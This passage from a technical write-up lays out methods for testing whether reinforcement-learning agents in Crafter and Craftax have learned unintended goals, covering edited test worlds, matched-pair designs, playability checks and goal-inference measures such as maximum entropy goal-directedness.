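Unrestricted swapping also produced worlds that looked very different from normal ones, and agents trained with it did worst on 20 normally generated test worlds. Agents trained with noise or restricted swaps did about as well as those trained normally. Ten swaps change at most 20 of the 2,304 cells on a floor, under 1%, but ACCEL can edit the same world many times, so the changes add up.

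A restricted swap is the most useful of the three edits for testing goals. The noise edit moves whole coastlines and mountains, so it can't isolate one feature. An unrestricted swap might put lava on the grass beside the player. A restricted swap, such as exchanging a diamond with a stone in the same mountain, moves the diamond without changing the number of each kind of tile, and leaves a landscape that the generator could have produced.

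### Changing how objects look

Stanić and colleagues built 15 altered versions of Crafter, which they call CrafterOOD (for "out of distribution"). Some change the colors of common objects, such as trees, cows, stones and zombies, giving each object three new looks besides the original. The researchers varied how often agents saw the new looks in training, then tested the agents in worlds that contained only the new looks.

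The table shows training and test scores, averaged over ten training seeds with 1 million steps each. PPO-CNN is a standard image network without memory. LSTM-SPCNN has memory and a larger image network. OC-SA divides the image into patches and learns which ones to attend to.

| Original look in training | Each new look in training | PPO-CNN | LSTM-SPCNN | OC-SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 9.2 → 9.2 | 11.5 → 11.6 | 9.7 → 9.7 |
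| 52% | 16% | 9.9 → 10.0 | 11.1 → 11.0 | 9.6 → 10.6 |
| 88% | 4% | 10.1 → 9.1 | 11.3 → 9.8 | 10.5 → 9.4 |
| 97% | 1% | 10.5 → 7.3 | 12.0 → 8.6 | 10.3 → 9.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 10.5 → 7.3 | 11.9 → 6.8 | 11.1 → 8.0 |

Agents that had never seen the objects' new appearances lost between 28% and 43% of their score. According to Stanić and colleagues, such an agent relies on chance or on objects that look the same as before, such as water and iron. An experimenter who recolored the cows and saw the agent head for iron might infer that its goal was iron, when iron was just one of the few things it still recognized.

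Appearance edits are therefore a poor way to test whether an agent wants cows, but they can separate goals that concern appearance itself, like the color and shape preferences in the maze experiments. To make such a test fair, the experimenter can train agents on several looks. In CrafterOOD, scores held up when each new look accounted for 16% of the objects in training. Because adding looks changes the training, the results apply to agents trained with varied colors.

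Craftax's numerical observations have no colors to change. The experimenter could swap the codes for two kinds of tile, but the agent would then treat each kind as the other.

### Changing how many objects there are

The other CrafterOOD worlds change the number of objects. The table gives the average counts in four of them.

| World | Trees | Coal | Cows | Zombies | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
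| Easy (×4) | 764 | 206 | 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Default | 189 | 50 | 26 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Mix (×4) | 764 | 206 | 100 | 60 | 38 |
| Hard (×4) | 52 | 12.5 | 6 | 60 | 38 |

PPO-CNN agents trained in default worlds scored 10.3% there and 11.3% in the easiest worlds. Agents trained in the easiest worlds scored between 13% and 15% there, so the agents trained in default worlds took only partial advantage of the extra resources. Agents trained in the easiest worlds scored only 8.8% in default worlds. The largest drop, from 14.6% to 3.0%, came when agents moved from the easiest worlds to the hardest.

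An agent's score can be lower in an edited world because the world may be harder or because the agent may lack practice in it. Agents that trained in default worlds scored 10.3% there, so the 8.8% partly reflects a lack of practice. An experimenter who has the resources to train a few agents in the edited world can make the same comparison for any edit.

Adding resources is safer than removing them. A meadow with ten cows is a good test of whether the agent attacks every cow in view, without risking starvation. With only six cows on the map, an agent could die before showing any preference. The meadow test has to run in the original Crafter, or in Craftax-Classic with its limit of three cows raised.

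### Changing the rules

Crafter's Python code is open, and *CrafterDojo* (2025) notes that researchers can easily customize its map and add new mechanics, items and tasks. The most thorough use of this is Mars, a version of Crafter with unfamiliar rules. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, wanted to know whether an AI system could work out the rules of a new world from experience and act on them. They change three kinds of thing:

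- Terrain: what lies next to what, and whether the player can walk on it or is hurt by it.
- Survival: what creatures do, and what happens when the player eats or drinks something.
- Task dependencies: which tool each material requires, what the player gets from mining it, and what tables, furnaces and tools require.

The program can combine such changes into many worlds. Tang and colleagues chose seven for their experiments: one for each of the three kinds of change, three that each combine two kinds, and one that combines all three.

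The Terrain world keeps every rule but puts coal next to grass, iron next to sand, and water next to stone, and the player starts on sand. In the Survival world, cows shoot arrows and provide no food, and the player can eat zombies safely.

The Task Dependency world reverses much of the achievement tree. Mining stone tiles by hand yields diamonds, and making a table requires two of them. Wood comes from grass, coal from diamond tiles and iron from coal tiles. Stone comes only from trees, and collecting it requires an iron pickaxe, so the player has to make an iron pickaxe before a stone one.

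Tang and colleagues trained PPO and DreamerV3 (the successor to DreamerV2) separately in each world for 1 million steps. They also took a DreamerV3 agent trained in ordinary Crafter and tested it in all seven worlds. The other methods in their study use GPT-4 and a text description of the screen. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds written reflections on past play, and Skill Library stores plans that worked. Induction from Reflection also has GPT-4 write down possible rules of the world.

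*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports later results. Its language-model agent compares its predictions with what happens, turns the rules it finds into short programs, and uses those programs to check each planned action. The table gives average rewards.

| World | PPO | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 trained in Crafter | ReAct | Reflexion | Skill Library | Induction from Reflection | WALL-E 2.0 |
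|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 1.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Terrain | −0.1 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Survival | −0.6 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| Task Dependency | 2.1 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Terrain and Survival | 0.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Terrain and Task | −0.7 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
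| Survival and Task | −0.6 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| All three | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Average of the seven altered worlds | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

The two DreamerV3 columns matter most for research on goals because they let researchers separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. The Crafter-trained agent earned 6.2 fewer points in the Terrain world than in ordinary Crafter. An agent trained in the Terrain world earned only 2.2 fewer points there than the Crafter-trained agent earned in ordinary Crafter, so about 4 of the 6.2 points come from unfamiliarity. In the Task Dependency world, unfamiliarity accounts for about 5.8 of the 8.5 points lost. These figures are rough because results varied by several points from one trial to the next.

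The Crafter-trained agent did surprisingly badly in the Terrain world. Tang and colleagues rank terrain changes as the easiest kind, but this agent did no better there than in the Survival world. An experimenter can't assume that an edit won't hurt an agent's performance just because it leaves the rules unchanged.

We can infer little from PPO's results because it had hardly learned the game. With default settings, it earned only 1.9 in ordinary Crafter. Stanić and colleagues showed that tuned PPO does much better with the same amount of training.

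### What an agent believes and what it wants

Rule changes can also mislead an observer about an agent's goals, because the agent may keep acting on the ordinary rules. In one case in Mars, GPT-4 correctly noted that a table requires two diamonds, then planned to gather more wood for it. Someone who saw only its actions might have inferred that it valued wood, but it was probably following what it knew about ordinary games.

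Frozen networks have a similar problem, as with the agent that keeps attacking cows after they stop restoring food.

A rule change can also make an achievement more common even if the agent's goal stays the same. The Skill Library agent collected diamonds more often in the Task Dependency world than in ordinary Crafter because the rules there let it mine them by hand in a single step.

For most pairs of goals, the experimenter should rearrange the world before changing its rules. Rule changes are more useful for testing whether an agent can learn from experience within an episode, which is the purpose of Mars. WALL-E 2.0 did this to some extent with only 5,600 steps of play. The language-model results date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

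### Whether anyone has shown goal misgeneralization in Crafter

None of the Crafter and Craftax experiments described so far demonstrates goal misgeneralization, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one that does. CrafterOOD and Mars come closest, since both test trained agents in changed worlds and find that they do worse. But their main results are rewards and scores, which do not show what the agents were trying to do. The agents might have competently pursued a different goal or wandered around and died.

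A convincing demonstration would have to show that the agent keeps its skills and that a specific unintended goal predicts how it uses them. The Terrain world suggests an example. In ordinary Crafter, iron lies in the mountains, so an agent could learn to head for the mountains and mine whatever it finds there. Suppose such an agent, carrying a stone pickaxe, walks past iron on a beach and continues to the mountains. It would resemble the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin, provided that it also mines iron on sand when it has nowhere else to go. Without that check, the agent might have passed the iron because it doesn't recognize iron on sand.

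### Building the four cow worlds

The cow example has three candidate goals: eating one cow per episode, keeping food up, and attacking any cow in view. Separating them takes four worlds, in which food is low (2) or full (9) and the player has or hasn't had an earlier meal. All four are versions of one Craftax-Classic scene. The player stands on open grass in daylight with full health, water and rest, a cow three cells away and no zombies in view. The inventory is the same in every version.

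Creatures are harder to place than tiles. Adding a cow in Craftax-Classic requires filling one of the three slots reserved for cows and marking it as active. The game also creates creatures near the player and removes them when the player moves far away, so a cow placed on the other side of the map may disappear before the agent reaches it, and an extra cow may appear near the player.

Changing the food level takes one edit, but switching the game state's entry for the Eat Cow achievement does not test whether an earlier meal affects the agent. The switch reduces the reward for the next cow from 1 to 0, but a frozen agent sees neither the entry nor the reward, so it hunts equally often in both worlds. An experimenter who used this edit to create the "already eaten" worlds would take the result as evidence that an earlier meal makes no difference to the agent, even though the edit could not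 have changed its behavior.

For an agent without memory, this leaves two worlds to test, one with low food and one with full food. An agent with memory has to live through the earlier meal:

| Test world | What happens before the test |
|---|---|
| Low food, no earlier meal | No cows appear, and food falls |
| Low food, earlier meal | Food falls, the agent eats a cow, and food falls again |
| Full food, no earlier meal | No cows appear, and food stays full |
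| Full food, earlier meal | Food falls, the agent eats a cow, and food then stays full |

Food has to fall before the meal because an agent that only wants to keep its food level up would ignore a cow when full. The test then begins at the same step in all four worlds. In the versions without a meal, the experimenter removes any cow that appears before the test. The network's memory has to run without a reset throughout, because a reset would erase any memory of the meal.

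The food level can also mislead an agent with memory. If the experimenter fills it by editing the state, the agent sees a sudden rise, as it does when it eats. The experimenter can avoid this in the third world by keeping the food level from falling instead of refilling it. A fifth world, in which the food level drops and then rises without any cow, shows whether the agent treats the rise as a meal.

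Some agents will not eat the cow they are offered. The experimenter should report how many refuse and leave them out of the comparison, because switching the achievement entry for them would bring back the original problem.

Other agents may eat the cow but not remember it. In the experiments with a hidden inventory, memory recovered only a small part of what the display had provided, which suggests that agents store their progress imperfectly. The test is therefore worth running both soon after the meal and a few hundred steps later. If the meal affects hunting only in the early test, the agent may have forgotten it by the later one.

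### Matched pairs of worlds

An experimenter can avoid a lot of noise by pairing each edited world with an ordinary one from the same seed, so that the two differ only in the edit. If the experimenter instead compares 100 edited worlds with 100 unrelated ordinary ones, some worlds will have more zombies or fewer trees.

The gain can be large. Let X and Y be the number of steps until the agent attacks a cow in the two worlds of a pair, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between them. The variance of the difference is:

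Var(X − Y) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

For unrelated worlds, ρ is 0 and the variance is 2σ². If ρ is 0.8, the variance is 0.4σ², so 100 matched pairs give as precise an estimate as 500 unmatched pairs.

The Survival world in Mars shows how much the starting position can matter. WALL-E 2.0 averaged a reward of 13.8 there, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Zhou and colleagues explain that the agent often died when it started near many arrow-shooting cows and did well when there were few. In a matched pair, both versions of the world would start with the same cows.

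Two worlds that start from the same seed can diverge after one is edited. Many Python games draw every creature's random numbers from one sequence, so an added cow uses numbers that would have gone to a zombie. Every creature may then move differently, including those far from the edit. The agent might meet a zombie in one world but not the other, for reasons unrelated to its goal.

Craftax is less prone to this problem. JAX programs pass the source of randomness explicitly to each function, and Craftax-Classic simulates the maximum number of creatures at every step, including inactive ones. An extra cow therefore need not change the random numbers that other creatures receive. An experimenter can check this by making the player stand still in both worlds and comparing where the zombies go.

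Once an edit makes the agent act differently, the original and edited episodes diverge, which makes later events hard to interpret. Suppose that moving an iron deposit leads the agent through a forest, where it finds a cow and eats it. Eating the cow resulted from the edit, but it isn't evidence of a food goal. The agent's first choice after it sees the edited object is usually easier to interpret than what it has done by the end of the episode.

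Two further precautions help:

- Run each pair several times with different random numbers. The agent draws its actions at random, so a single difference may be luck.
- Add pairs with an irrelevant edit, such as a tree swapped with grass in a corner that the agent never visits. If the agent's behavior differs in 10% of these pairs, a 10% difference in the real test means nothing.

### Checking that an edited world is playable

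An agent can't show that it wants iron if an edit has made iron unreachable. Tang and colleagues run several checks on their Mars worlds, and most are useful for other edits too.

The first check is that the player can obtain every item in at least one way and that every tool has a use. The second is for circular requirements. For example, if collecting wood required a wood pickaxe, the player could never get either, because making the pickaxe takes wood. The program represents the requirements as an and-or tree, where an "and" node lists things the player needs together, such as wood and a table, and an "or" node lists alternative sources, any one of which is enough. A depth-first search follows each branch and confirms that every achievement has a workable path.

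The player may be unable to reach the materials for a workable recipe, so another program checks the map against the rules. For example, if the player cannot walk through diamonds and needs stone to mine them, a ring of diamonds around the only stone makes both unobtainable.

The last automatic check simulates unlocking every achievement to see whether the world's materials last. Counting tiles at the start is not enough, because mining can leave new materials behind in Mars. Tang and colleagues also had skilled Crafter players try the seven worlds. After five episodes of practice, the players earned rewards of 16 to 18.

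Simpler edits are easier to check. After moving one diamond, the experimenter only has to confirm that a lava-free path leads to it and that the player can get an iron pickaxe. An agent known to pursue diamonds can also test the edited world. If it reaches the moved diamond, the world is playable, but if it fails, it may just lack the skill.

### Checking that it is familiar enough

A playable world can still be too unfamiliar for the agent. The seven Mars worlds passed all these checks, and human players did well in them, but the DreamerV3 agent trained on Crafter averaged only 3.6.

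The experimenter can check whether edited worlds are still familiar to the agent by measuring its success at a task that every candidate goal requires. To compare a diamond goal with an iron goal, they could record how often the agent makes a stone pickaxe. If it does so in 95% of ordinary worlds and 93% of edited ones, its basic skills still work in the edited worlds. If the figure falls to 40% in the edited worlds, a failure to collect diamonds there is weak evidence about its goal. The experimenter should set the lowest acceptable figure before running the test, because otherwise they could easily discard worlds that gave unwelcome results.

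This comparison can miss more specific failures. For example, an agent might make pickaxes as usual but fail to recognize iron beside sand. To check for this, the experimenter can build a small version of the edited scene that contains the tested object and no competing one. If the agent doesn't mine the iron there either, ignoring it in the full test is little evidence about the agent's goals.

The experimenter could also move iron out of the mountains a few cells at a time, first to the foot of the slope, then to the grass and finally to the beach, and record the agent's choice and its success at making a stone pickaxe at each step. If the agent stops going for the iron while its other skills hold steady, and it still mines iron in the small scene, a different goal is a plausible explanation. If its choices and skills change at the same step, the edit is probably too large.

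## Inferring the goal from what the agent does

Once an agent has played through the edited worlds, the experimenter has a recording of what it saw and did, and has to work out which candidate goal explains it best. The success rate for each achievement is the easiest summary to compute, but it is a poor guide to goals because it combines three things:

success rate = opportunity × willingness × skill

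Opportunity is the share of episodes in which the agent gets a chance to unlock the achievement, willingness is how often it tries when it has the chance, and skill is how often it succeeds when it tries. Evidence about the agent's goals comes mainly from willingness.

### What achievement rates rule out

A high rate of waking up doesn't rule out any goal, because random agents wake up in 93.6% of Crafter episodes, and the agents that Hafner trained on the game's reward with three different methods woke up no more often (92.5% to 93.3%).

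The chance rate also depends on what else the agent is doing. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023), in *AMAGO*, trained agents to follow written instructions in Crafter. One version had never seen the instruction to wake up. When given it, the agent woke up in only 4.5% of episodes, which they attribute to chance. Its episodes were limited to 2,000 steps, shorter than Hafner's, but the gap between the two rates is still very large. A competent agent with a different goal is therefore a better baseline than an agent that acts at random.

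The two exploration agents, which trained without the reward, drink in about half of their episodes, compared with 9.3% for random agents. This difference rules out luck, but the agents could be drinking because they seek novelty. PPO and Rainbow, two of the methods trained on the reward, drink in only 30.3% and 24.0% of episodes. Using these rates to infer how much each agent wants water would therefore rank the agents that were never rewarded for drinking highest.

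Hafner's rates come from training episodes, so they describe how an agent learned rather than what it does once trained. To study goals, the experimenter should compute rates from test episodes with frozen weights.

In full Craftax, the strongest agents defeat fewer zombies because they have left the surface for the dungeon. Matthews and colleagues found that their best agent, the one with memory, defeated zombies least often. An agent that valued defeating zombies above anything underground would have stayed on the surface, so the decline rules out that goal. But it is not evidence that the agents became less willing to fight the zombies they met.

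Suppose, for example, that an agent always wins its fights and attacks in 80% of the episodes in which it meets a zombie. Early in training it meets one in 90% of episodes, so its success rate is 72%. Later it meets one in only 50%, so the rate falls to 40%, although the agent is just as willing to attack. Counting attacks per encounter would avoid the mistake.

### Making two targets compete

An agent's willingness is easier to see when it has to choose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, some on one object and some on two objects in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Over 100 episodes per pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within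 200 steps.

The "neither" category matters because it separates failures from preferences. If an agent reaches the iron in 30% of episodes, the diamond in 10% and neither in 60%, it probably has trouble coping with the world. Reporting only that it prefers iron three to one would hide this.

Brown and Young also tested whether the choices were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choice between objects A and B with the formula:

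P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second, and the second over the third, 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.73% of those pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The training did not require this consistency, since most of these pairs never occurred in it.

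Crafter allows an even simpler test that requires no walking. An iron pickaxe and an iron sword both require wood, coal and iron, and both must be made near a table and a furnace. The experimenter can place the player there with enough material to make only one. An agent that wants only a diamond should make the pickaxe, so making the sword is evidence against that goal. Making the pickaxe is weaker evidence for it, because an agent that wants every achievement also needs a pickaxe. The experimenter can then provide a second set of materials and see whether the agent makes the sword. Human experts made the pickaxe in 26% of their games and the sword in 22%, but these success rates don't show which they preferred when iron was short.

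### Continuing after the reward, and paying for it

Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode, so what an agent does after earning that reward is evidence of its goal. Diamonds are especially useful because no tool in Crafter requires one, and the inventory display lets even an agent without memory see how many it has. Whether the agent mines a second diamond therefore helps distinguish an agent that wants only one from an agent that wants as many as possible. The game's achievement counts, unlike its success rates, record repeats.

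When a material has a use, the experimenter has to decide at what amount the agent has too much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could do this for keys because their test mazes had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had too many. The limit for wood is less clear because it depends on which tools the agent has yet to make.

An agent's choice to continue is weak evidence about its goal if continuing takes almost no effort. For example, mining a second diamond beside the first takes only a step or two, so training gives the agent little reason to stop. The evidence is stronger when the agent has to give something up to continue.

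Walking farther to reach a preferred target reduces the value of its reward only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour of 20 steps reduces that value to 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of the original. The agent sees only four cells to each side and three up or down, so most detours to a visible target are shorter than that. An observer can use these detours to detect a slight preference between two targets, but not to measure how strong a large preference is.

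The experimenter could use danger as a stronger deterrent by putting skeletons near a diamond, adding more until the agent stops going for it, and repeating the test with iron. An agent that accepts more skeletons for the diamond than for the iron probably values the diamond more. This only works if the agent recognizes the danger, so the experimenter should also check that it avoids skeletons when it has nothing to gain.

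### Analyzing the cow example

Suppose that an experimenter trains 10 agents with memory in Craftax-Classic and tests each one 200 times in each of the four cow worlds. That gives 2,000 episodes per world. The following hunting rates are invented:

| | No cow eaten yet | Cow already eaten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food low | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Food full | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.585 | |

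The effect of food is the difference between the row averages, 0.88 − 0.33 = 0.55. The effect of the earlier meal is the difference between the column averages, 0.625 − 0.585 = 0.04. The meal makes the same difference at both food levels, so the two effects add together.

An agent that wants to eat one cow per episode (goal A) should show a meal effect of 1 and no food effect. An agent that wants to keep its food up (goal B) should show a food effect of 1 and no meal effect, and an agent that attacks any cow in view (goal C) should show neither effect. An agent that wants all 22 achievements ignores a cow only when it is full and has already eaten one, so both effects should be 0.5. The invented results are closest to those expected for goal B.

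But B does not explain why the agents hunt in a third of the trials where their food is full. They might be stocking up, attacking cows out of habit or bumping into them by accident. A version of the scene without a cow would show how often the agents walk to that spot anyway. In the color and shape experiments, agents reached an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so accidents could explain much of this hunting.

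The experimenter also needs to know how far to trust the food effect of 0.55. Suppose that it varies between the 10 agents with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average is then:

0.20 / √10 = 0.063

If the experimenter instead treats all 2,000 episodes in each world as independent, the standard error comes from the four hunting rates pᵢ:

½ × √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / 2,000) = 0.009

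Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions:

| Question | Standard error | 95% interval for the food effect |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does food affect hunting, on average, in agents trained this way? | 0.063 | 0.41 to 0.69 |
| How strongly does food affect hunting, on average, in these 10 agents? | 0.009 | 0.53 to 0.57 |

A claim about what agents learn from the achievement reward has to use the larger error. Running more episodes would barely reduce that error, because with 200 trials per agent in each world, chance differences between episodes account for only about 2% of the variance between agents. Unlimited testing would lower it from 0.0632 to 0.0626, while halving it would take about 40 agents.

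The choice of error matters even more for the meal effect, which is estimated at 0.04. If this effect also has a standard deviation of 0.20 between agents, its 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, and training might well produce agents that ignore earlier meals. With the smaller error, the estimate is more than four standard errors from zero, and the experimenter would report that this kind of training makes agents remember their meals. The data support that conclusion only for the average of these 10 agents.

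### Comparing how well each goal predicts the actions

Averages like these use only one fact about each trial, whether the agent hunted. A more general method scores each candidate goal by how well it predicts the agent's actions:

1. For each candidate goal g, build a model that gives the probability of every action in every situation.
2. Look up the probability that the model gave to each action the agent took.
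3. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The total, L(g), is the log-likelihood of the goal.
4. Combine it with how plausible each goal seemed before the test, using Bayes' rule: P(g | actions) is proportional to P(g) × exp(L(g)).

Each model has to allow for mistakes by the agent. If a model of B gives 95% probability to the action it predicts, its average log-likelihood on the invented cow data is −0.71 per trial. This is worse than the −0.69 of a coin toss, because the model is often confident and wrong. The experimenter should fit each model's error rate to the data. The table uses fitted error rates for the three cow goals and for an agent that wants every achievement.

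| Candidate goal | Trials it predicts correctly | Average log-likelihood | Gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: eat one cow per episode | 52% | −0.692 | 0.001 |
| B: keep food up | 77.5% | −0.533 | 0.160 |
| C: attack any cow | 60.5% | −0.671 | 0.022 |
| All 22 achievements | 70% | −0.611 | 0.082 |

The best possible model, which knows the exact hunting rate in each world, gains 0.194. Goal B therefore captures over 80% of what anyone could predict from food and earlier meals. Without this upper limit, the experimenter would know only that B beats the other three goals, and all four could still predict poorly.

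The totals make the result look more certain than it is. Over 8,000 trials, B's log-likelihood is about 620 higher than that of wanting every achievement. But this lead and the error of 0.009 are both calculated as if every trial were independent evidence, when the trials come from only 10 agents. Scoring each agent separately and reporting how many of the 10 fit B best is more informative about the kind of training.

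Building the models for whole episodes is much harder. Scoring thousands of steps requires calculating, at every step, the probability that an agent seeking iron, for example, would take each of 17 actions. Those probabilities depend on how useful each action is for getting iron later, which nobody can calculate exactly in Craftax.

A known-goal agent offers a way around the problem. Its network already outputs a probability for every action, so the experimenter can give it the tested agent's observations in order and record what it would have done. This creates problems of its own:

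- Style can look like a goal. To reach a tree up and to the left, one agent goes up first and another goes left first. The experimenter should use several known-goal agents for each goal, with different training seeds, or score only larger decisions such as which target the agent reaches.
- A few actions can dominate the total. If a model gives an action a probability of one in a million, that step alone costs 13.8 in log-likelihood, as much as B gains over a coin toss in 86 cow trials. Mixing in a small chance of a random action limits the damage.
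- The tested agent may enter situations that the known-goal agent has never seen, where its predictions mean little.

The comparison also has to use edited worlds, because ordinary episodes can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behavior in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

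The candidate goal that fits an agent's behavior best can still predict little of that behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. If we assume it wants the cheese, the best prediction gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8, for an average log-likelihood of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The gains in the cow table are MEG scores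 calculated in the same way, with +1 for doing what the candidate goal calls for and −1 for not doing it.

For longer tasks, the method has to predict how a moderately competent agent would pursue the goal. For each level of success, it takes the most random behavior that achieves that level, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. A single number β, the rationality parameter, controls the level. At β = 0 the predicted agent acts at random, and as β increases it approaches perfect play. The calculation works as follows:

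1. Choose a utility function, which gives a number Uₜ for how well the goal is going at each step t.
2. Start at the last step and work backwards. The value of action a in state s is the average, over possible next states s′, of:

   Qₜ(s, a) = Uₜ + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)), summed over next actions a′

3. Predict each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Qₜ(s, a)).
4. Compare how much utility the real agent and the predicted agent get on average. If the real agent gets more, raise β, and if it gets less, lower it. Repeat from step 2 until they match.
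5. Add up the log-probabilities of the agent's actions and subtract the total for random guessing.

Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. The score is zero for anything the agent can't affect. But an agent that perfectly avoids cows scores as high as one that perfectly hunts them, since both are equally predictable from a utility function about cows. The experimenter therefore has to check the sign of β to tell them apart.

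MacDermott and colleagues tested the method in a grid of 4 by 10 cells, where an agent tries to reach a corner without falling off a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it off course. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still played perfectly, because succeeding at an easy task, such as waking up in Crafter, is weak evidence of trying.

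In a second version of the method, a neural network searches for the utility function that best predicts the agent's behavior. The score stayed high when the target area grew, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and the network could find that narrower goal. This version could be useful when the list of candidates is incomplete. But the search may miss the best function, so the score is only a lower limit.

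A high score for a goal doesn't show that the agent wants it for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect an outcome only through some earlier variable, the agent scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. In Crafter, an agent that wants only diamonds could easily get a high score for iron pickaxes. The proof doesn't strictly cover this case, because the player's movements after getting the pickaxe also affect whether it gets a diamond.

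Craftax makes several parts of the calculation difficult:

- Working backwards requires a value for every state. With 17 types of terrain on 4,096 cells, the terrain of Craftax-Classic alone could in principle take 17⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, a number with about 5,000 digits.
- The algorithms assume that the agent sees the whole state, but a Craftax agent sees only part of the map.
- The experimenter has to run the predicted agents in the game for each goal and each value of β. Craftax is fast enough for this, but training those agents approximately gives only an approximate score.
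- The result depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. An agent that is after something nobody measured gets a misleadingly low score.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be intractable in large environments. An exact calculation is still possible in a small scene. If the player and one cow are confined to the 63 visible cells, with no other creatures and a constant food level, the player's position, the direction it faces and the cow's position have at most 63 × 4 × 63 = 15,876 combinations. For 17 actions and 20 steps, that makes about 5.4 million values, or a few times as many if the program also tracks the cow's health, and a computer can easily handle either number.

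MEG also depends on where the experimenter measures it. Two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if one different action at the start leads them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behavior when conditions change, while a spurious one fits only by coincidence, but leave this to future work. One way to test the idea in Crafter would be to score the same agent in ordinary and edited worlds.

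### Testing the method on agents with known goals

An experimenter can't check what these methods infer about an ordinary Crafter agent, because nobody knows the agent's goal. To test the methods, the experimenter applies them to agents whose goals are known, using the same worlds, measures and calculations, and counts how often the methods infer the right goal.

The instruction-following version of Crafter that Grigsby and colleagues built is a good source of agents whose goals are known. An instruction is a sequence of one to five goals, such as "make stone pickaxe" or "travel to" a certain place, and the agent earns a reward only for completing the next goal in the sequence. The agent's network has a long memory. After an episode, the training program can replay it as if the instruction had asked for something the agent happened to do, so the agent also learns from goals it reached by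 accident. The table gives the agent's success rates on single-goal instructions.

| Instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Wake up | 99.9% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 97.8% |
| Eat cow | 96.6% |
| Collect coal | 90.1% |
| Defeat skeleton | 76.5% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% |

Instruction-following agents have a major advantage over agents trained separately on single rewards. The experimenter can change the goal by changing the instruction, without changing the weights, so differences in behavior can't come from differences in skill.

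The instructions also match the cow goals well. "Eat cow, travel to (50, 50)" should produce an agent that eats one cow and then ignores the rest, like A. "Eat cow" repeated five times should produce an agent that acts like C until it has eaten five cows. Grigsby and colleagues choose the goals in an instruction independently, so a goal can repeat. No instruction includes keeping the agent's food up, so B needs a separate agent rewarded for its food level.

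Grigsby and colleagues worry that their agents could ignore the instruction and go through everything they know until something earns a reward. To make this impractical, they added goals for traveling to points five cells apart all over the map. They also report that even when an agent fails an instruction to place stones at opposite ends of the map, it doesn't waste time on unrelated tasks. This is encouraging, but the success rates can't confirm that an agent is following its instruction, because an agent that did everything in turn would also eat a cow in most episodes. Before using such an agent, the experimenter should check how often it eats cows when instructed to do something else.

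The 0% for iron may also understate what the agent can do. In another version, with extra goals for getting close to rare resources, the agent still never collected iron when asked for iron alone. But it found iron nearly 40% of the time when the instruction also named the step before, as in "make stone pickaxe, collect iron". The agent evidently had the skill but needed to be told that step. A known-goal agent that fails a test may therefore be able to carry out the steps but not plan them.

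The test of the method should be blind, with one person choosing the instructions and another inferring the goals from the recordings alone. If the method is right for 18 of 20 agents, its true accuracy is probably between 68% and 99%, so a test with 20 agents can show that a method is bad but not that it is very good. The agents should differ in their training as well as their instructions, because giving 20 instructions to one network tests the method on only one set of weights.

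The test should also include agents whose goal is not among the candidates, as well as agents that act at random or look for novelty. The right answer for these agents is "none of the above". A method that confidently assigns a goal involving cows to an agent searching for water will make the same mistake with ordinary agents.

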